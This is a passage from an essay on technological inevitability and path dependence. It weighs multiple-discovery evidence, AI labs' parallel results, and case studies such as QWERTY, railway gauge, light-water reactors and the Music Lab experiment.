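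Cloning is a harder case. People could also have known in advance that it would pay off slowly, because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, but forecasters of the time still predicted it. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, quotes the physicist Richard Seed, who had announced that he would clone a human before anyone could ban it: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001 a magazine promised on its cover that somebody would clone a human within 12 months. Seed reasoned much as Barnett and colleagues do about AI, and the prediction failed. It is reasonable to make an exception for cloning because it pays off slowly, but the exception would be more convincing if believers in inevitability had made it in 2001.

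Nuclear weapons fit the argument less well than they seem to. Only nine countries have them. South Africa built some and then dismantled them, and many rich countries that could have built them never did. An ally's weapons may be a substitute for a country's own, but such a broad notion of "substitute" can explain away almost any case of restraint.

Luke Drago makes a general version of this complaint in *Technocalvinism*. He says Barnett and colleagues start with a claim about technologies in general and then narrow it to those that give a decisive advantage. After that, no example can count against them, because they can say that any technology people left undeveloped did not give a decisive advantage.

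Drago is right that the criterion can be misused in this way, but it can also be applied in advance, by checking whether a technology promises quick and large advantages and lacks a close substitute. AI as a whole plausibly meets both conditions. A particular design of AI does not, because another design that does the same work is a close substitute. The test that Barnett and colleagues propose therefore supports their claim that broad capabilities are hard to forgo, but not their claim that AI must arrive in roughly one way.

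Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the argument also treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. A civilisation that could act intentionally could choose its own path of technological development, and Kulveit thinks the trend is in that direction. The failed bans do come from a world with little of this ability, which is a reason to doubt extrapolating from them. But the objection includes no example of countries jointly giving up something as valuable as AI.

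### How much prerequisites settle

Part of the claim about prerequisites is documented. Étienne Fortier-Dubois has built a tech tree of real history, with more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections between them. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes it as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop.

A graph of this kind limits the order of inventions but does not fix it. Suppose that five technologies all require electricity and none requires any of the others. Electricity must come first, but the five can follow in any of 120 orders. Drago gives the example of tools for attacking computers and tools for defending them. Both require computers, but the graph does not require the attacking tools to come first.

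The graph also gives only the earliest possible date for an invention. Some inventions came soon after that date. Engineers were experimenting with pilotless aircraft during the First World War, little more than a decade after the Wright brothers first flew. The hourglass took far longer. It needs blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East were making about 2,000 years ago. All the prerequisites that we can name were in place by then, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, when Europeans already had mechanical clocks.

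Another difficulty is that not every ancestor of an invention is a prerequisite. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen built a camera that took pictures in quick succession, using a revolving mechanism borrowed from the Colt revolver. It inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which in turn probably inspired the movie camera that Thomas Edison's laboratory produced in 1891. The revolver is therefore an ancestor of cinema, but it doesn't follow that films depended on it. A tree of inventions drawn from history mixes prerequisites with accidents like this one, and they are hard to separate because we have only one history to look at.

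Isolated societies come closer to a second run of history. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigation, cities built on street grids, currency, the concept of zero, a hereditary nobility and standing armies.

Drago responds with the example of the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built an almost perfectly straight road more than 60 miles long, yet had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago notes that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

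Researchers may also choose societies that suit the theory. Maas warns in *No True Scotland* that if "civilisation" means a society with a certain set of technologies, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on them. Cahokia, in North America, had a complex, hierarchical society but no writing. Maas also points out that we know most about the societies that built in stone, since wooden structures burn or rot.

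On balance, isolated societies resemble one another more than one would expect if anything could happen. But they are alike only in broad outline, and the resemblance took thousands of years to appear. Mesopotamia had writing more than 2,000 years before Mexico did. Societies can therefore develop the same thing at very different times, and for AI even a difference of 20 years would matter a great deal.

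### Repeated discoveries

The main evidence for the view that AI would have come anyway is independent discovery, in which two or more people or groups reach the same result without knowing of each other's work. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Standard examples include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately, and evolution by natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace arrived at independently.

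Barnett and colleagues use three cases of independent discovery from engineering. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. The industry still uses this process. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. The telephone is a more doubtful case. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical designs on the same day in 1876, but historians have long argued over whether Bell's side learned of Gray's design from the patent office.

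Checking can rule out a large share of apparent independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examines 80 papers and classes 64 of them as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of these, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications. The other 34 were independent, and their authors openly acknowledged their rivals. The study also found many simultaneous discoveries among Nobel Prize-winning papers, though such papers are far from typical.

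The sociologist Robert Merton used such lists to propose that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made more than once, and that the ones made only once are what needs explaining. Barnett and colleagues quote him on this point, but Merton qualified it in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who succeeded, but they usually do not know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Merton warned that if a funding agency tried to save money by supporting only one group per problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for some time.

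Merton also thought that geniuses make a difference, even though others would eventually have made their discoveries. It would have taken many scientists, each finding a part, to match what one genius found. On this account, removing a genius causes a long delay or many short ones.

Merton also noted that a discovery can go unnoticed, so somebody has to make it again before it has any effect. Repeated discovery raises the chance that other scientists notice it. The repeated invention of backpropagation fits this description well.

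### Price's apple tree

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published a simple model which shows how little a list of multiples can prove. Imagine a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded pickers, each of whom reaches at random for one apple. The apples are possible discoveries and the pickers are scientists. On average each apple attracts one picker, and the chance that it attracts exactly $k$ is very close to

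$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

This is the Poisson distribution with an average of one. It gives these numbers:

| Pickers reaching for the same apple | Apples |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

So more than one person reaches for 264 of the apples. A sociologist who looked only at the 632 picked apples would find that 42% were multiples. Yet no apple was bound to be picked. If the pickers tried again on a full tree, each apple would have a 37% chance of being missed, including those that three people had reached for in the first round. A long list of multiples is therefore what we should expect when many people search at random, and it does not show that any particular discovery was inevitable.

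The model also shows that a person can be replaceable without the discovery being inevitable. Without any one picker, there is a 63% chance that somebody else would still have reached for the same apple.

Price's model does badly at predicting how many discoverers each multiple has. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compare four collections of multiples with the Poisson distribution. They find that the number of discoverers follows a power law, so discoveries with many discoverers are much more common than chance would make them. On Price's tree, fewer than one apple in 1,000 would attract six or more pickers. One of the four collections is Merton's own, which has 264 cases from 1600 to 1950. Price's total matches it closely, but this is weaker evidence for the model because anyone can match a total by choosing the size of the tree.

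One likely reason is that scientists, unlike the blindfolded apple pickers, can see which discoveries look promising, and more of them pursue those. If an apple attracts $m$ pickers on average, the chance that nobody picks it is $e^{-m}$, which is 37% when $m$ is 1, 5% when $m$ is 3, and less than 1% when $m$ is 5. A discovery could then be close to inevitable because many people were looking for it, while a less obvious one was a matter of luck. Another possible reason is that scientists influence one another. Li and colleagues conclude that multiples are not independent events, which weakens any argument that treats each one as a separate rerun of history.

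### How likely is it that somebody else would have done it?

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to measure the rate of independent discovery across whole fields. Lists of famous cases cannot give that rate.

In 1966 Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% per project if they were halfway through on average. Hill and Stein found a similar figure for biologists who work out the structures of proteins: more than one team was independently working on about 2.9% of the proteins. Their database records nearly all finished work, because researchers usually deposit each structure there before they publish, and the entry stays confidential until then.

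The rate for patents is much lower. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, and the patent office ruled on cases where two applicants claimed the same invention. It made 1,329 such rulings between 1998 and 2014. Even if every one concerned a real double invention, they would make up only 0.02% of successful applications.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does for 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Most papers, then, would probably have no replacement for decades. This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but Clancy accepts that it may rise as knowledge around the gap fills in, or fall as the field moves on.

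It also assumes that all ideas are alike, but some are much more sought after than others. Among proteins, the most sought-after group received nearly 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that it goes unfound for 20 years drops to 12%. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk is robust, while the positions of its branches and twigs are not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance was not apparent beforehand, because few people were trying to make them.

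Both kinds may occur in AI. Researchers had wanted since the 1950s to build a computer that could converse, and companies could see that it would be valuable. Many people were therefore trying to build one, but far fewer were working toward any particular arrangement of a network's layers.

### One literature or two

Even a perfectly documented multiple discovery is also limited as evidence, because co-discoverers usually read the same journals, use the same instruments and worry about the same unsolved problems. Merton made this point when he wrote that distant scientists respond to the same social and intellectual forces. When two scientists reach the same result, this shows that either could have replaced the other, given everything else about the field, but not that the field had to be working on that problem.

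Arthur's model of increasing returns predicts that people will often make the same discovery independently. Once a field has locked in to one approach, nearly everyone in it faces the same next problem, and several people are likely to solve it at about the same time. We should therefore expect repeated discovery whether small events set the direction long ago or the direction was inevitable, which means that finding it doesn't favor either view.

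A better test would split one scientific community in two and see whether the two groups' research stays similar. War has done this more than once. Clancy describes work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%, and the two sides' paper titles became less alike each year of the war. They stopped diverging when the journals began to circulate again, but did not fully converge.

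During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed areas of mathematics that few Americans worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

These cases show that research topics diverge within a few years once researchers stop reading one another's work. It is less clear whether the most important results diverge too. Clancy notes that American mathematics as a whole did not obviously improve much when the Soviet work arrived. The main ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or both sides may have found them independently. AI has never been through a comparable split. Chinese and American laboratories read each other's papers, so their similar systems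 are weak evidence that isolated laboratories would have built the same thing.

### Independent discovery in AI

Reasoning models are a recent example of several laboratories arriving at similar methods. These are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more time to work on each answer, but it kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published papers on comparable models within days of each other. Both had found that they could mostly reward the model for correct final answers, without the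 elaborate search procedures that many researchers thought necessary.

DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have worked out their methods separately from each other, but neither was independent of OpenAI, since both knew that o1 existed and roughly what kind of training had produced it. That knowledge helps a great deal, because a company that knows an approach works can fund it without worrying that the money will be wasted. Without OpenAI's work, the delay would therefore probably have been longer than the four months between its announcement and the Chinese papers.

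The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came even closer together. This problem, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs written by AI, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. After so long without a proof, two on one day can hardly be a coincidence. One plausible explanation, which Barnett and colleagues would give, is that both companies' models had recently become good enough. Another is that a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does. The shared release date doesn't show when each company found its proof, which could have been weeks or months apart, or whether news of one effort had encouraged the other.

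The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published in December 2026, says that the two companies independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weakness or different ones. If the weaknesses were different, this is not a multiple in Merton's sense, although it would still show that two companies had reached a similar level of ability at about the same time.

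In all these cases the companies drew on the same published research and trained broadly similar neural networks. The cases are good evidence that by 2024 the absence of one leading laboratory would have delayed particular results by months or perhaps a year or two, not decades. This evidence is about when a capability arrives and who reaches it first. The cases are poor evidence about design, because none of the companies started from a different design.

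### Steering the order and the form

Drago defends a version of a third view, between these two, that people can do little to prevent broad capabilities but can influence the order in which technologies arrive and the form they take. Like Barnett and colleagues, he has a commercial interest in the answer, because his company, Workshop Labs, wants to build AI that serves individual users.

Drago agrees that inventions depend on earlier ones and that several people often see the next step at once. But he thinks people can still speed up protective or helpful technologies relative to harmful ones, a strategy called differential technological development. His main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but governments and investors paid for solar and wind power before they were competitive. Manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as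 they made more of it, and renewables can now compete on cost.

This is a strong reply to the Mechanize argument about nuclear power. People created the substitute on purpose in this case, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of a substitute as a fact about a technology. The example also fits Arthur's point that early subsidies achieve the most. However, the world added clean electricity to fossil fuels rather than simply replacing them, so the example is much stronger evidence that people can steer technology than that they can prevent it.

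Drago's other examples are mostly about timing. The United States reached the Moon through an enormous government effort that ordinary commercial incentives would not have produced. He argues that AI came early for similar reasons, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. He infers that the world is decades closer to general intelligence as a result, and cites how much experts have shortened their forecasts since 2020. That inference is weak, because experts also shorten their forecasts when they find that a problem was easier than they had thought, whoever was working on it.

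Drago hopes for AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them. He expects a large market for it, because workers will pay for tools that keep them employed, and he expects the tools to improve as more people use them. But he thinks this opportunity may not last, because if automation takes away enough people's incomes, they will no longer be able to pay for such tools. Part of his case was that AI agents in 2025 were still clumsy while assisting tools were already useful. That part is already out of date, since by late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes Barnett and colleagues' point about the room-cleaning robots harder to dismiss, at least for software.

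In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy reaches a similar middle position with a more general argument. New technologies are often combinations of old ones, and inventors can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. The 1,550 technologies in Fortier-Dubois's tree, for example, could form about 1.2 million pairs and 619 million groups of three. Inventors also choose somewhat haphazardly which combinations to try, and the ideas that get an early lead tend to keep it. These points favour the view that small events matter.

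Clancy then gives three reasons why small events have limited influence. Most combinations may be useless, in which case inventors who start in different places will end up at the same few that work. The regularities of nature are the same for everyone, and researchers can discover them by many paths. Human inventors can also look ahead, unlike biological evolution.

Whether competing AI developers end up with the same design therefore depends largely on how many designs work. If only one kind of system can reach a given level of ability, competition will eventually lead every developer to it. The older image-recognition design that nearly caught up with the transformer is some evidence that more than one kind can. When two designs perform about equally well, developers can choose between them on other grounds, such as how easily people can inspect what the system is doing.

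## What QWERTY and other standards show about accidents that last

Economists have argued about whether a choice between similar designs can outlast the reasons for it. Their main example is the QWERTY keyboard, named for the first six letters of its top letter row. By 1873, Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, and his partners had nearly settled on this layout for a typewriter whose moving parts kept jamming. Laptops and phones have no such parts, but most still use the layout.

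### Paul David's argument

Sholes's typewriter had a ring of metal typebars, each with a character at its tip. Pressing a key swung a typebar up against the underside of the paper. If it stuck there, every further keystroke printed the same letter, and the typist didn't find out until somebody lifted the carriage. Sholes started with the keys in alphabetical order and spent about six years improving the machine, partly by rearranging the keys to reduce jams. In 1873 the firearms manufacturer E. Remington and Sons took over production.

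The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY had only a small lead at first. QWERTY typewriters cost $125 and sold slowly, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 in the United States. Rival inventors had already built typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, put the letters DHIATENSOR in one row, because those ten letters can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

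David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Touch typists memorise the positions of the keys, and from the beginning they learned the positions on Remington's machines. David names three conditions that then locked QWERTY in:

- Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system must fit one another. A typewriter was of little use to an office that could not hire anyone who knew its keyboard.
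- Economies of scale mean that the system becomes cheaper for each user as it grows. Every office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY, and every typist who learned it gave offices another reason to buy one.
- Quasi-irreversibility of investment means that people cannot cheaply undo what they have paid for. A typist who had memorised one layout would have to unlearn it to use another.

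Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could leave for another firm. Meanwhile, changing the keys was getting cheaper for manufacturers. Manufacturers therefore built machines to suit the existing typists, although retraining typists to use a better machine might have served everyone better in the long run.

David also made the stronger claim that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a comparison with the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in 1936. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard would repay the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

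This account combines three claims: that QWERTY arose by accident, that it is inferior today, and that it persists because it was first. Any of them could be true without the others, and most of the evidence bears on only one.

### The typing tests

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence for the claim that QWERTY is an inferior keyboard layout and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative.

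Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) recounts that neither the Navy's library nor the Library of Congress could produce the Navy report, and that a copy eventually turned up with an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%. A second group of 18 typists, who had further training on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and gained only 28%.

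Liebowitz and Margolis give several reasons to distrust this comparison. The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group. It measures the Dvorak typists' progress from the first test to the last, but the QWERTY typists' progress from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging raises the QWERTY typists' measured starting speed and lowers their measured final speed. By Liebowitz and Margolis's calculation, the higher starting speed alone cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half. Finally, the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies was Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard and, by one account, conducted the experiment himself.

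A better test followed in 1956, when the US government was considering Dvorak keyboards for its staff. Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University used 20 typists to compare retraining on the two layouts. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) reports Strong's finding that retraining on Dvorak had no advantage over further training on QWERTY and would never repay its cost. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this study had faults too, and its sample was small, but it was designed as a controlled comparison. David's article doesn't mention it.

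Later ergonomic studies suggest a small difference. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who has surveyed the dispute, reports that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at between 2% and 6%, while the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates about 10%. QWERTY may therefore be slightly inferior for trained typists, but by much less than the Navy report suggested.

An advantage of this size would seldom justify retraining. Suppose someone types for two hours a day and would be 5% faster on Dvorak. Switching would save them just under six minutes a day. If retraining took 83 hours, as in the Navy test, they would need about 870 working days, or three and a half years, to recover that time.

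### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees, according to how much harm it does. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, quotes their definitions:

| Degree | What happens | Could people have done better? |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice is costly to leave, but it is as good as any other | No |
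| Second | The choice turns out worse than an alternative | Not with what they knew at the time |
| Third | The choice is worse than an alternative | Yes, a feasible remedy existed and nobody took it |

Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that nobody had documented a case of it. If a better standard were worth its switching costs, somebody could make money by promoting it, for example by selling it below cost until enough people had adopted it.

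This classification suits a dispute about whether governments should intervene in markets, which is what Liebowitz and Margolis cared about most. But history could have gone differently even in first-degree cases. If two layouts are equally good and early luck determines which one everybody uses, the layout is contingent even though nobody is worse off.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, made a similar distinction in reply. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why no insurance company with 3,000 typists had found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this argument circular because it assumes that markets correct their mistakes, then treats the absence of a correction as proof that there was no mistake. The most profitable keyboard for one company, given the keyboards and typists that already exist, may not be the one that would have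 been best for everyone at the start. David also objected that the sceptics placed the whole burden of proof on their opponents without showing that the existing keyboard was close to the best possible.

The objection about circularity is fair, but it doesn't make the Navy evidence more reliable. Anyone who calls QWERTY the wrong system still has to show that another would have been better.

David's reply is more useful for what it says about accidents. A "historical accident" can be a deliberate decision made for good reasons, so long as those reasons have little to do with the later consequences that interest us. It need not be random, irrational or even unpredictable. To establish path dependence, David requires that there were several workable paths, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon have drifted back to a common one. He also requires that an accident in this sense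 determined which path people took.

### How well QWERTY prevented jams

The economist Neil Kay tested whether the layout was an accident in the more ordinary sense. He confirmed through repeated trials on an 1896 Remington No. 7 that typebars were most likely to jam when they were neighbours in the ring and the typist struck them in quick succession. A good layout would therefore seldom put two letters side by side in the ring if they often came together in English words.

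Neighbours in the ring were not neighbours on the keyboard. In the Remington No. 7, the top two rows of keys alternated around one half of the ring. One of these rows held the numbers, which kept nearly all the letters of the other apart. The bottom two rows, both mostly letters, alternated around the other half. Together with Q, which sat next to A, they formed one unbroken string of 16 letters:

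QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK

The string contains 15 neighbouring pairs, such as QA and AZ. Kay counted how often each pair occurs, in either order, in an electronic text of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. Kay then worked out which letters would have been neighbours if the same machine had used the Dvorak layout or alphabetical order, and counted those pairs too.

| Layout | Neighbouring pairs in the novel | Roughly one in every |
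|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

Alphabetical order does badly mainly because it puts O next to W, and the novel contains OW or WO 4,396 times. Dvorak puts H next to W, which is a problem in every "which" and "what". The worst pairs for QWERTY are AZ and HN, which appear 52 times each.

An earlier paper, Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, had found a similar pattern on the first Remington model. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, QWERTY produced 146 neighbouring pairs and alphabetical order 5,599. The paper also casts doubt on a popular story that Sholes listed the commonest letter pairs in English and separated them. With 44 typebars in a ring, two given letters end up apart 95% of the time even if you place all the characters at random:

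$$1 - \frac{2}{43} \approx 0.95$$

Alphabetical order also separates all the most common letter pairs, but it fails to separate pairs that are only fairly common. QWERTY does well because the letters it places next to each other rarely occur together in English. Sholes would not have arrived at that arrangement by working from a list of the most common pairs.

Keyboards for other languages suggest that somebody followed this principle on purpose. German keyboards swap Y and Z, Italian ones used to swap W and Z, and French ones swap both W with Z and A with Q. Each swap puts a letter that is rare in that language into the crowded half of the ring. Kay counted only the four letter sequences that distinguish each layout. In the Italian novel *I Promessi Sposi*, these occur 3,375 times for QWERTY and three times for the Italian layout. In the Dickens novel, the counts are 52 and 3,774. A result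 that repeats across languages is very unlikely to be luck.

Kay's counts show how often neighbouring letters occur together, but not how often real typewriters jammed. QWERTY is also only one of many layouts that keep common pairs apart. Swapping V and J, for example, would still have put only rare pairs next to each other. So the jamming problem explains why Sholes needed a layout of this kind, but not why this particular one became the standard.

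### What the inventors' papers add

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) looked for the inventors' reasons in about 600 letters, patents and financial records that belonged to James Densmore, Sholes's partner and financier. They found only a few minor references to the keyboard's design.

Galbraith and Kay think this silence protected a trade secret. Sholes could not patent an abstract principle, and a patent on the layout would have required him to explain why it worked. An 1878 patent shows the layout in a drawing but does not claim it. A competitor could therefore copy the keyboard but would not know how to improve it or adapt it to a different machine.

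The silence fits equally well with the inventors having considered the layout one small repair among many. In November 1872, Densmore typed a letter on a newly rearranged keyboard. He reported that he was soon used to it and that the change made little difference, though it would be better to have all the machines alike. In 1877, the partners were still discussing keyboards with more keys and more rows. The papers are therefore weak evidence about why the inventors chose QWERTY, but they show that the layout was still open to change four years after Remington took over production.

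One of Sholes's letters also counts against the common belief that he meant to slow typists down. In it, he calculated that typing 60 words a minute allows only a sixth of a second for each character, and warned that losing even a small part of that time would slow the machine a great deal.

### Why it stayed

In 1897 Underwood introduced a typewriter whose typebars struck the front of the paper, so typists could see what they were writing. The new arrangement of typebars put different letters side by side, which removed QWERTY's advantage against jamming. According to Kay, Dvorak would have jammed less on these machines. Underwood kept QWERTY because it was already the standard, and typists put up with jams for decades. From the early 1960s IBM sold an electric typewriter with a revolving ball in place of typebars, which ended jamming for every layout, but QWERTY remained the standard.

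The Italian layout would have suited Spanish well, because Z is common in Spanish and W is rare. In a Spanish novel of the period, Kay found 1,330 occurrences of the sequences peculiar to QWERTY and only one of those peculiar to the Italian layout. Yet the Spanish-speaking world uses QWERTY, even though it solved the original problem badly for Spanish. Kay tentatively suggests that Remington considered the Spanish market too small to justify a separate design, and that American exports then established QWERTY there.

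Galbraith and Kay reject path dependence as the reason for QWERTY's survival. They point out that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software, and hardly anyone abandons QWERTY. But the software doesn't change the user's habits, or the keyboards at work and in other people's houses. Their argument is stronger for children who have not yet learned to type, but children also use keyboards at school, and the possible gain from switching is only a few per cent.

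Puffert judges that Liebowitz and Margolis were right about the cost of switching but never refuted David's account of how QWERTY got ahead. They argued that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but presented no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. David, by contrast, had shown that independent schools and manuals taught touch typing on QWERTY.

The evidence bears on the three claims as follows:

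| Evidence | It arose by accident | It is inferior today | It persists because it was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing tests | – | Slightly at most | – |
| Kay's letter counts | Against | – | – |
| Densmore's papers | Weakly against | – | – |
| Underwood and Spanish keyboards | – | – | For |
| Free rearrangement | – | Weakly against | Weakly against |

Kay drew apparently opposite conclusions from nearly the same evidence. In a 2011 paper, Kay called QWERTY highly path dependent because it solved a problem that no longer exists, and in a 2013 paper argued that QWERTY would beat Dvorak in every rerun of history and that luck had nothing to do with it. These conclusions can be reconciled. A layout that suited typebars prone to jamming, and is still used now that the typebars are gone, is path dependent because present conditions alone do not explain it. It is contingent only if some small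 event could have produced a different layout. If the typewriter would have had the same jamming problem and the same solution in every possible history, QWERTY would be path dependent without being contingent.

Edison patented a printing wheel without typebars in 1872, a year before Remington took up Sholes's machine. If a typewriter of that kind had reached offices first, typists might well have learned a layout designed without regard to typebar jams.

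### Railway gauge

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a clearer case because nobody chose the winning gauge for its merits. Somewhat more than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert traces it to the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson kept that gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for early railways in Europe and North America. A rival team for the same contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches.

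Most engineers since then have preferred a wider gauge. Stephenson's gauge has outlasted all the original track and rolling stock because railways replace track and trains at different times, and each replacement has to fit what is already there. A new line also benefits from having the same gauge as its neighbours.

Unlike the keyboard, railways also have several parallel histories that can be compared. Different regions began with different gauges, often because of who happened to be the engineer, and many regions kept them. Australia and Argentina each still have three. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion has deterred Spain from changing it. The laws of mechanics are the same in all these countries, so their different gauges are good evidence that several outcomes were stable. Where neighbouring regions did agree on one gauge, it was always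 one of the earliest.

The wrong width itself has cost little. Engineers who would choose a wider gauge today do not think the gain would justify conversion, and trains run at 300 kilometres an hour on Stephenson's gauge. The mixture of gauges has cost much more, because passengers and freight must change trains, or the trains must change wheels, wherever two gauges meet. The accident affected the design of railways but had little effect on when people got them.

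Leaving an old standard can also be difficult because the costs and gains fall to different people. British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the 20th century. One study that Puffert reports estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other private owners held many of the old wagons, regulations protected them, and a railway would save little until most of the wagons were gone. The railways changed to larger wagons only after the government nationalised both them and the mines. Another historian defends the small wagons as a convenient way to deliver small loads. If the estimate is about right, though, the small wagons were a much more expensive accident than QWERTY, and may even be a case of third-degree path dependence.

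### Nuclear reactors

A standard can also last when its users do not need to match one another. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which cool the fuel with ordinary water, even though one station gains nothing directly from having the same type of reactor as another.

The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design won because of temporary circumstances. Engineers had developed it for nuclear submarines. During the Cold War the United States wanted to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear power quickly, so it adapted the reactor it already had instead of waiting to find the best one. Puffert explains that each new light-water reactor then gave engineers more experience with the type, so it remained the sensible choice for the next customer. Cowan gave scientific and engineering reasons to think that other designs might have been better if developed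 equally.

The reactor case is good evidence that a head start gained for an unrelated purpose can decide which design gets developed, as it did when chips made for video games were adopted for AI. The evidence that the losing designs were better is weaker, because nobody has developed them as far. Canada and Britain built many reactors of other types, so the alternatives worked, but that doesn't show they would have been cheaper.

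The Cold War was also a large event. If a small event mattered, it was that the navy's reactor happened to be ready when politicians wanted a power station. Someone forecasting electricity supply in 1945 would probably not have considered how a submarine's reactor would be cooled.

### The same market, eight times over

Sociologists have tested the role of early luck directly by running several copies of one market. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the experiment, usually called the Music Lab, in 2006. Its 14,341 participants visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

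The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. Visitors in one group saw only the songs and band names. Visitors in the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, also saw a download count for each song, which started at zero and included only downloads by earlier members of their own world. The researchers used the choices of the group without counts to measure quality, in the limited sense of how much people liked a song when nobody influenced them.

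The eight worlds produced different hits, so quality alone did not determine success. "Lockdown," by the band 52metro, ranked 26th out of 48 songs on quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than in the group without download counts. The differences between worlds and the gap between popular and unpopular songs both grew when the researchers made the early leaders easier to find by listing songs in order of downloads instead of placing them randomly on the page.

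Quality still limited the results, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Even a song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

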